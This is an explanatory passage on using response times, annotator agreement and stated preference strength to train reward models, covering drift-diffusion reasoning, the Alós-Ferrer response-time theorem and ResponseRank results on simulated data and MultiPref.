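In the gamble, the labeller would take 0.9 seconds on average to pick winning over the safe outcome if winning is worth 11, and 1.1 seconds if it is worth 9. The program could tell the two cases apart nine times in ten with about 35 timed answers, but would need about 50,000 untimed ones. Recorded times also include looking at the options and pressing a key, however. If these added a delay that varied by about 2 seconds between answers, the program would need about 700 timed answers, even if it knew the average delay.

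Response times could also help when labellers disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate people's average preference from one timed answer per person, without knowing who gave which answer. The method gives quick answers more weight. In the earlier group with an intense minority, the majority who prefer A would take 1.25 seconds on average, and the minority who prefer B would take a third of a second. On average, the weighted answers would correctly put B ahead by 3.4 points.

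This works only if everyone waits for the same amount of evidence before choosing. Otherwise, a hasty person appears to have a strong preference. On simulated data and on data about choices between earlier and later payments, the method did about as well as a version that was given that amount in advance, while the error of a method that ignored response times stopped shrinking. Echenique and colleagues have not yet tested the method on judgments of chatbot answers.

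### Using times without a link function

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about the mind. In *Time will tell* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that response times can reveal which option is better under far weaker assumptions. They assume only that the perceived difference between the options varies around the true one, and that a larger perceived difference always leads to a faster answer.

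Without response times, even a clear majority of choices doesn't prove that an option is better. A person might pick A 70% of the time with a perceived advantage of 1, and B 30% of the time with a perceived advantage of 5. B is then better by 0.8 on average. Response times can reveal this because the person would choose B unusually quickly.

Let $p$ be the share of choices for A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of each option's choices that take no longer than $t$. The theorem says that A is at least as good as B if

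$$(1-p)\,F_B(t) \le p\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every time } t$$

To pass the test, the running count of answers for A must never fall behind the count for B when all answers are timed from the same starting moment. Since quick answers reflect large perceived differences, large differences in A's favour are then at least as common as equally large ones in B's favour, so the average difference can't favour B. The test requires no link function and works even if nobody knows how quickly response times fall as the perceived difference grows.

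To compare the sizes of two gaps, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone picks A over B in 80 of 100 answers. The perceived gap was below zero in the other 20, so with symmetric noise it was more than twice the true gap in 20 of the answers where the person picked A. These must be the 20 fastest choices of A, so the time of the 20th fastest corresponds to twice the true gap. If the person picks A over C in 90 of 100 answers, the time of the tenth fastest choice of A corresponds to twice the true gap between A and C.

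If choosing A over B takes 2 seconds and choosing A over C takes 1.5 seconds, C must be further below A than B is. This holds even if the person was less careful on one of the pairs, although that would mislead a program that relied on error rates. The same comparison would settle the gamble with even odds, which depends only on which of two gaps is larger. But the method needs many timed answers to each pair, and the same perceived difference has to take the same time on both pairs.

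### Ranking comparisons by strength

Reward models usually learn from one label per pair, which is too little for these tests. *ResponseRank* describes a method that uses times or other signs of strength in this setting. It divides the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all the answers from one annotator. In each group it ranks the comparisons from the fastest to the slowest, then places an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. The program fits rewards that make these rankings probable, using a model that picks the items of a ranking one at a time:

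$$P(\text{comparison } j \text{ comes next}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_{i \text{ not yet ranked}} e^{\Delta_i}}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the chosen option's fitted lead over the rejected one. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. The observed ranking has a probability of 42% with leads of 1.7 and 0.5, but only 32% with equal leads of 1.1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would favor the equal leads, because it doesn't use information about which preference is stronger. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

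To check whether a program has learned strength of preference, the researchers correlate the sizes of the true and fitted reward gaps across random pairs of options. A score of 1 means that the fitted gaps are an increasing linear function of the true gaps, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. The score doesn't depend on the unit of the rewards, or directly on how many pairs are in the right order. It requires the true rewards, which are available only in simulations.

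The simulations used options with 20 attributes, a randomly generated utility function and 50 training comparisons per run. One simulated labeller made no errors, another made logistic errors, and a third followed the drift-diffusion model. The last two erred about 8% of the time. The program also had to handle five groups of answers that differed greatly in speed. The table gives the average score for recovered strength over 100 runs.

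| Training method | Error-free labels | Logistic errors | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ResponseRank, without groups | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank, with shuffled times | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

*ResponseRank* matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. On error-free labels, it also ordered 82% of new pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Bradley-Terry. But its advantage depends on informative response times and on comparing them only within groups of similar cases. When the times were shuffled or the groups removed, it recovered less about preference strength than a program that ignored times.

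In the first row, Bradley-Terry training recovered strength equally well from labels with and without errors. In another set of runs, the scores were 0.52 without errors and 0.50 with logistic errors. Most of the program's information about the gaps must have come from the order of many different options and the smoothness of its network. With only 50 labels, an 8% error rate produces about four errors, which is very few to measure anything with. This result shows how little errors may contribute in a small dataset, but it doesn't contradict the theorems about noisy labels, which concern much larger ones.

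### Tests on real annotations

The same researchers tested the method on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of chatbot answers. They trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair and tried several signals of preference strength. The scores are 30-run averages on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
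| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Recorded time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |

Agreement worked best, matching Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. It is also the signal most like an error rate, because it ranks pairs by how consistently people chose the same answer. But it requires four annotators per pair, so 30% fewer pairs means about 2.8 times as many labels. The experiment doesn't show whether those annotators would have been more useful labelling new pairs. Pooled agreement also can't distinguish weak preferences from preferences that differ between annotators.

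The small gain from stated strength could be due to chance (p = 0.41). A third of those comparisons had no partner with a different grade, so the method treated them as ordinary choices.

Recorded response times were no better than random rankings. They included the time annotators spent grading their preference, judging several aspects of each answer and giving reasons, as well as choosing. For a given annotator, longer texts took more time (a correlation of 0.47), but faster answers were only weakly associated with stronger agreement (−0.08). Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05, so text length explained part of that association. A simpler task in which annotators only had to choose might give better results.

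The researchers also trained simulated agents, using the true difference in return as the signal of strength. The agents reached a higher final reward than with Bradley-Terry in three of four tasks, but each result averaged only five runs and most differences were within the margin of error.

### Costs and weaknesses compared with error rates

| Signal | Cost beyond one choice per pair | Assumption | Main weakness |
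|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Several answers by the same person, spaced apart | Equal gaps lead to equal error rates | Almost no errors on obvious pairs |
| Stated amount | About 6–10% more time | An extra dollar always has the same value | Nobody has to pay |
| Grade | One more choice on the same screen | A grade means the same on every prompt | Few levels, which people use differently |
| Response time | Almost none | Equal gaps take equally long | Reading and other tasks hide the decision |
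| Agreement | Several people per pair | People share the same preferences | A firm split looks like a weak preference |

Stated amounts have the clearest advantage when every choice is obvious. People can say that correct medical advice is worth 500 times as much as better spelling, even if they would never pick the worse answer in either case. Error rates can't reflect this difference in importance when the better answer is easy to see, and response times probably can't either, since people spot an obvious spelling mistake quickly. None of these signals directly shows how much risk a person would accept, so researchers would have to ask about lotteries to measure that.

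Error rates have an advantage too, because people don't have to put a number on their own preferences. Someone who has never thought about the dollar value of a chatbot answer may invent one on the spot. People could also exaggerate an amount or a grade to give their preferences more weight, or hurry if they knew quick answers counted for more.

Researchers can test these signals against each other by asking the same people to answer twice. In the small study of chatbots that remember their users, people repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones. If the repeat rates followed the Bradley-Terry model, the preference strengths would be about 1.7 and 0.9, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. Llama 2's margins for its highest and third-highest grades had a ratio of 3 to 1. The study is too small to distinguish between these ratios. A few hundred pairs with grades, stated amounts,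 response times and several answers per person would allow a much better test.
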